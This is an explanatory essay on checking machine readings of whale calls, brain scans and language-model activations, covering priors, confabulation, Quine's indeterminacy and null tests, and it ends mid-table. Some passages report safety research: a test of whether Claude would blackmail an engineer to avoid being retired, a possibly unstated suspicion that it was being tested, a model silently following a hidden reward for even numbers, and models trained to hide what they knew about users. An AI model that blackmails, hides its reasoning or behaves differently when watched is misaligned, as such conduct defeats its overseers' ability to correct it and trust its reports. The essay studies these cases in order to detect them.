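# Validating machine interpretations of minds that cannot confirm or deny them

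## Three kinds of machine reading, and why no one can check the answer

Scientists increasingly use machine learning to interpret minds they cannot simply question. Biologists apply it to animal calls, neuroscientists to brain scans, and AI researchers to the numbers inside language models such as Claude. Each group builds a *decoder*, a system that turns a signal into a *reading*, which is a label, picture or sentence that people can understand.

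Engineers normally test a decoder against *ground truth*, the thing the reading should describe. Speech recognition is easy to test this way, because a person can type out what the speaker said and compare it with the decoder's output. No such transcript exists for what a whale means by a pattern of clicks, what someone pictures with their eyes shut, or what a language model infers about its user. Researchers in all three fields have had to look for other evidence.

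### What goes in and what comes out

Sperm whales exchange *codas* when they socialise. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) defines these as short, stereotyped sequences of clicks, and each clan has its own dialect. Off Dominica the whales often use a coda of two slow clicks and three quick ones, according to Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. A decoder called *WhaleLM* uses a run of codas to predict what the whales are doing and what they will do next, but it does not translate the codas into sentences. It learned from recordings of sounds and behaviour from one population in the eastern Caribbean. Its builders report high accuracy and found that up to eight earlier codas in an exchange help with the prediction.

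Other animal decoders answer in words. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) describes a model that takes a recording and a typed question and returns text, such as the species, the type of call or the caller's stage of life. It learned from pairs of sound and text covering animal recordings, human speech and music. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) built a much broader training set for it, with 44 million such pairs from 6.5 million clips. Some of the text started as field notes, which a general-purpose language model rewrote as questions and answers. That step can add unsupported claims, or details that nobody could hear in the clip, so the team filters the results. Such filters don't catch mistakes in the notes themselves, so if an observer misjudged why a bird was calling, the decoder will tend to learn the same mistake.

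*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) turns brain scans into English sentences. Six volunteers watched video clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Crowdworkers wrote captions for the clips, and a language model turned each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Horikawa then fitted a linear model to predict those numbers from the scans. To interpret a new scan, the method uses the linear model to predict its numbers, then searches for an English sentence whose numbers match. The search starts from a placeholder that carries no information. In each of 100 rounds, a second language model proposes words, and the method keeps the candidates that match best. The new scan can come from someone watching an unfamiliar clip or recalling it.

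The sentences convey relations as well as objects. Horikawa illustrates the difference with "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". The method still works when the analysis leaves out the brain's language network. The volunteers were Japanese and not native English speakers, so the English wording presumably comes from the decoder rather than from anything they were silently saying.

The third case needs some vocabulary. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, for each token, it holds a long list of numbers, and that list is an *activation*. Researchers can inspect every number, but the numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and several tools exist to interpret them:

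- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "ends with 91".
- An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. One could hand it activations from a film review and ask whether the sentiment was positive.
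- A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) takes no question. It is a pair of language models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other rebuilds the activation from those words. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good rebuild.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the NLA at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One of the paper's readings comes from a safety test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. In this transcript the model did not, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it took the situation for a test. Given activations from the transcript, the NLA produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

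The input was a single activation, and the output was a few short paragraphs that included this sentence. Before the reward-based stage, the describing model was trained on activations paired with summaries by another Claude model, which had been instructed to write what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. An NLA therefore starts out imitating one model's guesses about how a model thinks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases.

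### The common pipeline

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct mental pictures and finds that almost every method has the same two stages. The first converts the brain response into an intermediate representation, a list of numbers that should capture its content. A *generator* then turns those numbers into a picture.

Horikawa's method works the same way but produces a sentence instead of a picture. So do audio-language models, in which an audio encoder converts the recording into numbers and a language model writes text from them. The NLA combines the stages by inserting the activation into a language model where a word would normally go, and the model then writes text. Nobody can identify which part of the activation produced a given phrase, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the describing model a black box.

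The two stages usually learn from very different amounts of data. Brain scans are scarce, while the generator has typically been trained on an enormous number of pictures or texts unrelated to the person in the scanner. Many methods keep the generator frozen, meaning that the brain data never adjust it. Such a generator can turn nearly any list of numbers into a convincing photograph. A decoder's *prior* is what it would output, or treat as likely, before it receives the signal. Zhang and colleagues warn that a strong prior can yield photorealistic images only weakly tied to the brain. A picture's sharpness is therefore poor evidence of how much the scan contributed.

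Horikawa chose a linear first stage and a word-by-word search because earlier captioning models could build a well-formed sentence from information about objects alone, inventing the relations between them. *WhaleLM* avoids this problem because it has no prose generator, though it can still predict the wrong behaviour.

### Why the ground truth is missing

The difficulty is most obvious with the whale, since nobody can ask it in words what it meant. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026) reports that scientists still know little about what dolphin sounds mean after decades of research, partly because dolphins process sound differently from people. Teaching an animal some human words is only a limited help. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes experiments by Federico Rossano of the University of California San Diego with dogs whose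 owners had given them buttons that each speak a word. Many dogs looked to the door at "outside" and wagged their tails at "play", no matter who pressed the button. Rossano concludes that dogs respond to the words themselves. Critics answer that this leaves open what the words mean to the dog. "Outside" could name a place or an activity, or it could just be the noise that comes before the door opens.

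People can usually talk, which helps in checking a machine's interpretation but does not settle whether it is right. Some cannot, and Horikawa suggests that mind captioning might one day help people with aphasia, who have difficulty expressing themselves in language. Imagination raises a separate problem because the experimenter never sees the imagined thing and knows only the cue that prompted it. When a volunteer recalls a picture memorised earlier, that picture can stand in for the mental image, but no such picture exists when the volunteer imagines something from a concept alone. Zhang and colleagues found that every reconstruction earlier studies had scored as an image was of a recalled picture. The volunteer could describe the image afterwards, but that description is another report about an inner state, and someone would have to check it too.

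A language model will answer any question about itself, and fluently. The doubt is whether the answer describes what is going on inside. Karvonen and colleagues worked with models whose makers had trained them to tailor their replies to the user's gender and also to deny knowing it. There the false answer was deliberate engineering, but a mismatch can arise without any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. (The effect was brittle: small changes to the prompt altered it, and it did not seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.)

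Researchers have only a trace of the whale's or the volunteer's inner state, either a sound or a blurred map of blood flow, so better recording equipment would help. It wouldn't help with Claude, because researchers already have the language model's complete set of numbers but no agreed account of what they mean.

### Four claims that a reading can make

Press coverage and sometimes papers run together several claims that need separate evidence. Suppose a decoder attached the reading "we are about to dive" to some whale coda. (The example is invented.) A person who repeats that reading might be claiming any of the following:

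1. *Information.* Codas of this kind tend to come before dives, so an observer can predict one from the other.
2. *Use.* The whales themselves rely on the connection. Those that hear the coda act differently because they heard it.
3. *Meaning.* The coda is about diving, and is not, say, a call for company that whales happen to make before they go down.
4. *Experience.* Making or hearing the coda feels like something to the whale.

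None of these implies the next. A cough carries information about an infection, and a doctor can use that information, but the patient is not coughing to communicate.

Research on animal decoders mostly tests what information calls contain. *WhaleLM* does this by predicting behaviour. In tests by Plachouras and colleagues, an updated version of their audio-language model matched the human label on 88% of call-type questions. This shows that the recordings contain the information people use to sort calls, but not how the animals sort them. Claims about information also have to be specific. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* notes that the coda of two slow and three quick clicks did not reliably distinguish one whale from another within a family unit. That coda may still be informative about other things. Biologists test how animals use calls by playing calls back to them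 and watching the response.

Researchers still disagree about meaning. Gašper Beguš, a linguist with the whale research group Project CETI, speculates that sperm whales may vary the sound of their clicks to convey meaning, much as people do with vowels. Science News reports that Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher at the University of St Andrews, called the comparison "completely nonsense". Some developers deliberately set the question of meaning aside. Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* describes WhAM, a model that generates codas from their acoustic structure alone. The Earth Species Project, the organisation behind NatureLM-audio, does not assume that animal signals have human-like syntax and treats the patterns its models find as candidates for biologists to test.

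Brain studies also test information first. Horikawa generated sentences from scans of people watching clips, and these sentences identified the right clip from 100 about half the time, compared with once in 100 by guessing. Brain studies can also partly test meaning, because the experimenter knows what was on the screen and can check whether the sentence is about that. Use is harder to test because a linear model may exploit a pattern that the rest of the brain ignores. On experience, Horikawa found that the sentences best matched the captions that the volunteers had rated as close to what they perceived. This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to testing experience, and it depends on trusting the volunteers' reports.

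Use is easiest to test in language models, because researchers can change an activation and see whether the output changes. Meaning is harder to test, and most of the work on NLAs concerns it. None of the NLA experiments tests experience, so none bears on whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, does refer to Claude's "thoughts", and the reading from the blackmail test contains the word "feels", but the NLA's describing model produced that word.

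### Confabulation

Some patients with memory loss fill a gap with an invented story and believe it, which neurologists call *confabulation*. In a decoder, confabulation is a fluent, specific reading that the signal does not support, produced without intent to deceive. Even a true reading can be a confabulation if the decoder based it on what is usually the case rather than on the signal. Vague or garbled readings don't count, even when they are wrong.

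In an example from Anthropic, researchers ran an NLA on a rhyming couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, and the NLA's description included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers could easily catch the error because they had the couplet. The sentence about a constructed scenario came from the same kind of system and was worded just as confidently, but there is no text to check it against.

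## When a fluent account can be wrong, and when data can settle what a signal means

The couplet about the carrot did not mention a white jacket, so the one in the NLA's description must have come from elsewhere, most likely the describing model's prior. Probability theory shows when a decoder will add such details and why the result reads so well. Even a decoder that makes full use of the signal has a separate problem, because several readings can fit the signal equally well. Philosophers have argued about this problem since at least 1960, and computer scientists have more recently proved theorems about it.

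### How a decoder falls back on its prior

Decoding means working backwards from a signal to the state that produced it. Zhang and colleagues express the reconstruction of mental images as a search for the state *s* that makes this product as large as possible:

p(signal | s) × p(s)

Here p(signal | s) is the probability of recording this signal if the subject is in state s, so it measures how well s fits the data. The prior, p(s), is the probability of s before anyone looks at the signal. Few decoders calculate the two separately. An image generator or language model learns its prior from training data, and this prior affects the output even though nobody writes it down.

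If the signal is pure noise, p(signal | s) is the same for every state s, so the decoder outputs the state with the largest p(s), which is the one that was most likely beforehand. Its sentences or pictures are as well formed as ever. They may even be more plausible, because the signal no longer shifts the output towards unusual states.

An invented example puts numbers on this. A group of whales spends 60% of its time feeding, 30% socialising and 10% resting. Each minute, an underwater microphone either picks up a coda or does not. It picks one up in 80% of the minutes when the whales are socialising and in 20% of all other minutes. For a minute with a coda, the decoder's sums look like this:

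| Activity | Prior | Chance of a coda | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Socialising | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Resting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Socialising has the largest product, so it is the decoder's reading, with a probability of 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. For a minute without a coda, the same calculation gives feeding, with a probability of 77%. Over many minutes, the decoder is right 72% of the time.

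If the microphone's cable is cut, the decoder answers "feeding" every minute and is right 60% of the time. Reporting that figure as its accuracy would be correct, but the decoder is right in every feeding minute and wrong in all the others. Averaging its separate scores for the three activities gives 33%, the same as picking an activity at random.

A damaged microphone might instead register a coda in 60% of socialising minutes and 40% of the rest. A coda would then lower the probability of feeding from 60% to 52%, and silence would raise it to 67%, so the recording contains some information. But feeding is still the most likely activity either way, so the decoder gives the same answer as it did with the cable cut. A decoder whose answer doesn't change is therefore poor evidence that the signal is empty, because the information may be too weak to overturn the prior.

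Many generators draw each output at random according to its probability instead of always picking the most likely one. With the cable cut, such a decoder would be right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). It would probably convince more people, though, because its answers would change from minute to minute, as a real reading would.

Most real decoders use the signal only partly. They take the broad category from it and the details from the prior. Zhang and colleagues describe how an image generator's output becomes more like a typical picture of the inferred category as it depends less on the brain, while remaining just as fluent. An NLA could in principle produce its sentence about a "constructed scenario" this way. The activation might show only that the text concerns blackmail, and the describing model might add what a language model would typically think about such a text.

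Common scores can miss the problem. One widely used test checks whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct picture or to one wrong picture. A decoder that recovers only the picture's category will succeed whenever the two pictures belong to different categories, and will be right half the time when they don't. With k equally common categories, it scores 1 − 1/(2k). Zhang and colleagues point out that this comes to 75% for two categories and 95% for ten.

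Horikawa's test, which required identifying the right clip out of 100, is harder to pass this way. If the clips fell into ten groups of ten, a decoder that recovered only the group would identify the right clip 10% of the time. Horikawa's sentences did far better, so the scans must have contributed a good deal, though not necessarily to every word.

### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's charity

Repairing the cable fixes the whale decoder, but no repair can help when two readings predict exactly the same signal. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translation always has this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit".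 She has already worked out the words for yes and no, so she tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker says yes to every rabbit and no to an owl.

A second translator proposes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached rabbit's ear, so every answer that supports the first translation supports this one equally. Another candidate is "rabbit time-slice", a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and there are infinitely many more.

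Quine concluded that no fact determines which of these translations is right, whereas most people first assume that one is right and the translator cannot tell which. He held that physical facts must settle any question that has an answer, and that the physical facts relevant to translation are the speaker's dispositions to say yes and no, so if those dispositions do not settle which translation is right, no other fact does.

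Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, separates the two steps in this argument. The first is that behaviour fits indefinitely many schemes for matching words to things, and the second is that only behaviour determines what words refer to. One can accept the first and reject the second, which is especially open to question when researchers can look inside the subject. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts two programmes from the 1970s, both called *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson tried to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including internal mechanisms. For a neural network, Lewis's approach can use its structure, weights, activations and history as well as its inputs and outputs. These extra facts will rule out some readings, but perhaps not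 Quine's, because an activation that responds to rabbits will usually respond to attached rabbit ears as well.

Whether someone agrees to a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. If the speaker says "gavagai" when a hare goes by, the word may apply to hares, or it may mean "rabbit" and she has mistaken the hare for one. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly reasonable and mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, meaning that the speaker's beliefs fit together logically, and correspondence, meaning that she responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would and is usually right about them. A translation is therefore probably wrong if it has her often reporting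 rabbits where there are none.

Charity rules out many rival interpretations, but not all of them. Stokhof, in *Random thoughts on random topics*, explains that it works at the level of whole sentences and beliefs, so it does not fix which objects the individual words pick out. Davidson did not regard this as a loss, because he thought it was a mistake to see meanings as built up from such objects. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless for someone building a decoder, since nobody's plans depend on whether a whale is referring to squid or to undetached squid parts.

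In the product above, charity is a prior that raises p(s) for interpretations that make the subject sensible by the interpreter's standards. This prior lets the interpreter choose among endless rival interpretations, but it also lets a decoder confabulate. Whether it helps or misleads depends on how closely the subject resembles the interpreter. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, Davidson held that correct attribution of beliefs requires sensitivity to norms of coherence and rationality. Those norms are a safe starting point with a human stranger, but they may not hold for a whale or for a language model that learned from millions of people who disagreed with one another.

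### A code with two calls

Some ambiguities seem as impossible to resolve as Quine's until someone makes the right observation. For example, a bird species might have two calls, *tik* and *tok*. Researchers know that one announces a left turn and the other a right turn, but not which is which. They have a thousand hours of sound and no video. The birds turn left as often as right, and 70% of the time they turn the same way as the last time.

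The sequence *tik, tik, tok* has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 whether *tik* means left or right. Every other possible sequence also has the same probability under both meanings, because swapping left and right doesn't change the probabilities of these birds' turns. So a researcher who starts with even odds between the two meanings will still have even odds after a million calls.

Now suppose someone films the birds, and they do what they announce 90% of the time. A bird calls *tik* and turns left. This has a probability of 0.9 if *tik* means left and 0.1 if it means right, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of left. A second such observation makes them 81 to 1. A few seconds of video are enough to separate the two meanings, which a thousand hours of sound could not do. Statisticians would say that the sound alone lacked *identifiability*, the property that the available data fit only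 one interpretation, and that adding the video supplied it.

A camera isn't the only remedy. If most of the food lay to the left, the birds would turn left more often, and the commoner call would probably mean left. Researchers could then solve the code from sound alone, provided they knew about the food. The trouble came from the symmetry between left and right, and any known lopsidedness in the birds' world would break it. (Other questions would stay open. *Tik* might mean "towards the sea", which only birds flying in the opposite direction could rule out.)

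### Translation without parallel texts

A whole language has many such lopsided facts. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), of the whale research group Project CETI, study when these are enough to translate a language with no dictionary, bilingual speaker or matched texts. Computers can already translate between English and French with few or no matched texts. The usual explanation is that a simple transformation turns the overall pattern of one language into that of the other. This does not work for whales, because they do not discuss many of the things people do, such as smartphones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require only that each translation be something that could plausibly be said, not that the translations as a whole resemble ordinary English.

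To define a correct translation, they imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. A translator's error is the share of messages it translates differently than she does. Where English has no suitable words, she might offer "(something about echolocation)".

Their procedure starts with a set of candidate translators. Each one translates all the recorded messages, and the procedure picks the one whose translations have the highest total probability under a prior over English texts. A language model can supply that prior. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, assigns over 1,000 times as much probability to a calf having nursed from its mother as from its father. With no text before it, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" is about 13 times as likely under GPT-3 as the same sentence with "squid" in place of "cheeseburger". When "A sperm whale said:" comes first, the squid sentence is more than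 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one.

This scoring rule uses plausibility alone, so the safeguard against confabulation is that one translator must handle every message by the same rules. A decoder that could invent a new story for each call would always find something plausible. A fixed translator that wrongly renders "reef" as "ocean basin" must do so everywhere, and it will eventually produce something implausible, such as a passage that puts sea turtles in the deep ocean. In the paper's example, GPT-3 gives the correct pair of paragraphs a probability of about 10⁻²² and the consistently wrong pair about 10⁻²⁵, a thousand times less.

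Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for two deliberately simple models of language. In the *knowledge graph* model, every message reports a link between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". In their example, one of three Welsh sentences contains *siarc* twice. Only one of the four English sentences, "sharks eat sharks", repeats a noun, so *siarc* is probably "shark". *Eog* is the only other noun that appears with *siarc*, which makes it "salmon", and *bennog* must then be "herring".

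Suppose English has n nouns, the whales have words for r of the same things, and each thing has d links on average. Let α measure how far the two sets of links agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. After m recorded messages, with at least 99% probability, the winning translator's error is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

The second term shrinks as recordings accumulate. The first does not depend on m, so that error could remain however many recordings we collect. It comes from patterns that occur in more than one place and so can be mistaken for each other, like left and right in the bird code. It falls as d rises, which is why a richer language may be easier to translate. A dictionary for r things has r entries, but r things can have up to r² links. Going from 5 things to 50 means ten times as many entries to work out, but up to a hundred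 times as many links to use as clues. Common ground (α) matters even more than d, because if α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same.

The *common nonsense* model assumes no grammar. It relies on the fact that some things make no sense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Say that a fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense of this kind. Whenever a translator gets a message wrong, it has a chance α of producing nonsense and giving itself away. A translator that gets a fraction e of messages wrong therefore survives m messages with a probability of roughly exp(−αem). If there are N candidates, those with error e will probably all be gone once N × exp(−αem) falls below one. Rearranging gives

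e ≈ ln N / (αm)

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this bound, up to a constant. In their version, however, m cannot exceed the number of different messages in the language, since repeats give no new information. They also prove that for some sets of candidates no method could do much better.

The change causes trouble if animal signals are simple. Suppose an animal has 20 calls, each with a different one of 20 meanings. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them, a number whose natural logarithm is about 42. If a tenth of all texts are nonsense, the formula gives an upper limit on the error of 42 / (0.1 × 20), or 21. An error cannot exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing, and another decade of recording would not help because there would still be only 20 calls. Researchers would have to watch what the animals do, as with the camera. Goldwasser and colleagues note that several animals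 combine signals into larger meanings, but a system with only a few combinations would still be small.

The proofs also need generous assumptions. The correct translator must be among the candidates, and the prior must never give a true translation zero probability. English must be able to express everything in the other language. The set of candidates must also be limited, because the bound is useless if any call could mean anything in any context. The theorems cover the number of messages needed but not the computing time, which may be enormous. The team's tests used computer-generated languages. Those for the knowledge graph model had ten English words and at most ten foreign ones, few enough to try every possible dictionary. In these tests, errors did fall as the languages grew and as they agreed more.

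When the assumptions fail, the procedure still returns the best-scoring candidate without any warning, even if the calls express only excitement and have no English translation. It also penalizes a translator for a correct translation to which a language model assigns a low probability. In an extension of the theory, Goldwasser and colleagues allow translations that lose information, and they balance a translation's naturalness against how well the original call can be recovered from it. If naturalness gets all the weight, every message might be translated as "Hello".

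Results with human languages are another reason for caution. The theory suggests that translating without matched texts should need about as much data as translating with them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it works less well, even with several orders of magnitude more data. They call their work a first step, and it shows that the lack of a dictionary does not by itself make translation impossible. They also doubt that success would be obvious, because two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

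### Four ways for an explanation to fail

People who study neural networks have the same trouble with rival explanations, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). (The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model of a network that should correctly answer a chosen set of questions, such as what the network would output if a certain activation had a different value. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one permitted candidate answers those questions best.

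The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. The bird code can illustrate each of them:

- *Estimation error.* The researchers film only ten turns, and by bad luck most of the birds that call *tik* go the wrong way. More data, repeated studies and standard statistical corrections help.
- *Misspecification.* The researchers consider only directions, but the calls really signal how alarmed the bird is. Even the best direction code then predicts badly, and the large remaining error is the warning sign.
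- *Non-identifiability.* With sound alone, both codes fit perfectly. More sound doesn't help, and neither does a more careful calculation of the margin of error.
- *Measuring something other than the claim.* The researchers show that a computer can tell a bird's age from its calls, then report that birds tell each other their ages. The measurement may be flawless, but it concerns information and the claim concerns use.

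In work on networks, the last failure often occurs when researchers train a simple classifier to pick out a concept from activations, then cite its success as evidence that the network computes the concept. The information may already have been present in the input words. Comparisons with untrained networks catch many such cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because several explanations can still fit the data after every correction that statisticians normally make.

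The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources that need different remedies. One is *underspecification*, which means that the data are too thin to choose among the candidate explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, including sparse autoencoders. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance only simple ones, but decoders that answer in prose allow almost any paragraph of English. The paper considers natural-language explanations particularly prone to confabulation, because many plausible stories can account for the same behaviour after the fact.

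*Overdetermination* means that the system actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that disable parts of a network and observe the effect. In the paper's example, two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher disables B, finds that the network still works, and concludes that A explains the behaviour, while a colleague who disables A concludes that B does.

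A further experiment can show that both A and B contribute. If we set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the colleague, who thought that B alone produced the output, would have predicted 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the first researcher's claim about A in the same way. Preferring the simplest explanation would not have settled the question, because A alone and B alone are equally simple, and it would have ruled out the correct answer.

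The right experiment was easy to find because the network had only two components. In a large network, backup mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will expose them. But they can still intervene anywhere in the network, which isn't possible with a whale.

### One true explanation, or only useful ones

Researchers disagree about what they are looking for when they choose among explanations. *Realists* hold that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. On this view, an interpretation such as "the model suspects a test" is true or false whether or not anyone benefits from believing it. Many researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks assume this. Networks are also a favourable case for realism because researchers can inspect every number in them and repeat any experiment exactly.

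Pragmatists treat explanations as tools for predicting and controlling a system. An engineer fixing a bug and a regulator assessing a risk may need different descriptions of the same network, and neither is the one true account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists and holds that people are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to score it. But once they have chosen, which explanation scores best is an objective matter. If several score equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just their favourite.

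The realist's best objection is that false accounts can be useful. The whale decoder with the cut cable is right 60% of the time, so a tour operator could use it to plan boat trips quite successfully. The paper partly concedes this, warning that an empty explanation can still do well on a test of usefulness unless researchers also run the method on a system known to lack the mechanism. The pragmatist can reply that realists have no special access to the truth. To claim they have found the real algorithm, realists need evidence that rules out the alternatives, which is what identifiability provides.

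Realists and pragmatists can usually agree on what to do next. Suppose one person thinks Claude suspected a test in the blackmail transcript, and another thinks the NLA supplied the suspicion from its prior. If the suspicion was there and affected what the model did, weakening it should change the model's behaviour, whereas if the NLA supplied it, there is nothing to weaken. A realist will call the result evidence about what the model was thinking and a pragmatist will call it evidence about which description works better, but both would run the experiment. Their disagreement affects the answer only for rival interpretations like "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", which no experiment could separate.

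## Running the decoder on noise, scrambled signals and untrained networks

A decoder that relies on its prior keeps producing readings after the signal has gone, as the whale decoder did after its cable was cut. Researchers can check for this with a *null test*, in which they run the whole decoding procedure on an input that cannot contain the state in question. If the output is as good as usual, the usual output was no evidence that the decoder was reading anything.

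### A dead salmon in the scanner

In the best-known null test, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon with fMRI. They had bought it at a fish market an hour earlier, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) reports that the experimenters showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. A standard analysis of the time found places in the scan where the signal seemed to respond to the photographs.

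An fMRI scan divides the head into small cubes called voxels, typically about 130,000 of them, and the analysis tests each one separately. Suppose it flags a voxel if chance alone would produce a response that strong only once in 1,000 tests. It will then flag about 130 voxels even when nothing is happening in the brain.

The remedy is to correct for *multiple comparisons*, which means demanding more of each test when there are many. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan below 5%, each voxel has to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 130,000, or about 1 in 2.6 million. Random flicker in a dead fish doesn't get that far, so the salmon's response disappears. Bennett told Live Science that the poster was aimed at the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics. (Some bloggers took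 it to mean that the fish was still thinking.)

### Scrambled scans and the best of five

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the false positives in the dead salmon's scan because each voxel either passes a threshold or fails it. An image generator has no such threshold and would produce a picture even from the salmon's scan, so researchers have to test whether its pictures are any better when the scan is real.

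Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* on Takagi and Nishimoto's method, which reconstructs photographs from brain scans of people looking at them. For each test photograph, Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures and kept the one that image-recognition networks scored as most similar to the photograph.

The test data contain a value for each voxel for each photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values separately across the photographs, so every voxel kept its usual range of values but the combined patterns no longer matched any photograph. They fed these scrambled patterns to the decoder, generated five pictures for each and kept the best. The results still looked convincing.

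The selection step explains much of this, because picking the best of five requires knowing the right answer. The limited variety of the decoder's outputs also contributes. The photographs in the dataset fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. If a decoder chose at random among 40 equally common groups, a single picture would match the right group 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five would match it 12% of the time. Across 1,000 test photographs, that would give about 120 successes from which to choose examples for a figure.

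Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly sort the scan into a category from the training data and hallucinate the rest. The methods' poor results on a dataset with new test categories fit that conclusion. But the shuffling experiment discredits only the hand-picked pictures, and doesn't show that real scans contribute nothing.

A fairer comparison uses the same prior on both sides. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of mental imagery, collect results from experiments in which people judged two reconstructions made by the same method, one from the right scan and one from a different brain pattern. Both pictures are then about equally realistic, and if the method doesn't use the scan, the reconstruction from the right scan will win half the time. With Takagi and Nishimoto's method, it won 49.6% of the time for photographs the volunteers were viewing, which is no better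 than chance. With Brain-Diffuser, which Shirakawa's team had also criticised but whose developers had never selected the best of five, it won 80% of the time. So two decoders with similarly polished output can differ greatly in how much they use brain activity, although much of Brain-Diffuser's 80% could have come from getting the category right.

### Sentences from scalp recordings, and from noise

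*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much cheaper than fMRI and needs no surgery, so a decoder that turned EEG into sentences would help people who cannot speak. Several groups reported good scores for such decoders. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked how the decoders score when random numbers replace the EEG.

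Jo and colleagues used EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The decoder received 840 measurements for each word that a reader's eyes rested on, and a pretrained language model wrote the sentence. The researchers trained some decoders on EEG and others on noise, then tested each on both, with and without *teacher forcing*.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it, so one early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. To prevent this during training, developers normally use teacher forcing, which replaces the model's previous word with the correct one at every step. Earlier studies had left teacher forcing on during testing too. The decoder therefore had the correct first eight words when it guessed the ninth, and a language model can often make a decent guess from those words alone. Nobody could use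 such a decoder on a patient, because they would already have to know what the patient wanted to say.

The table gives the results for two of the language models. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, no help | T5, teacher forcing | T5, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
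| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 43.5 | 16.6 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 | 43.5 | 15.4 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 | 43.5 | 16.0 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.5 |

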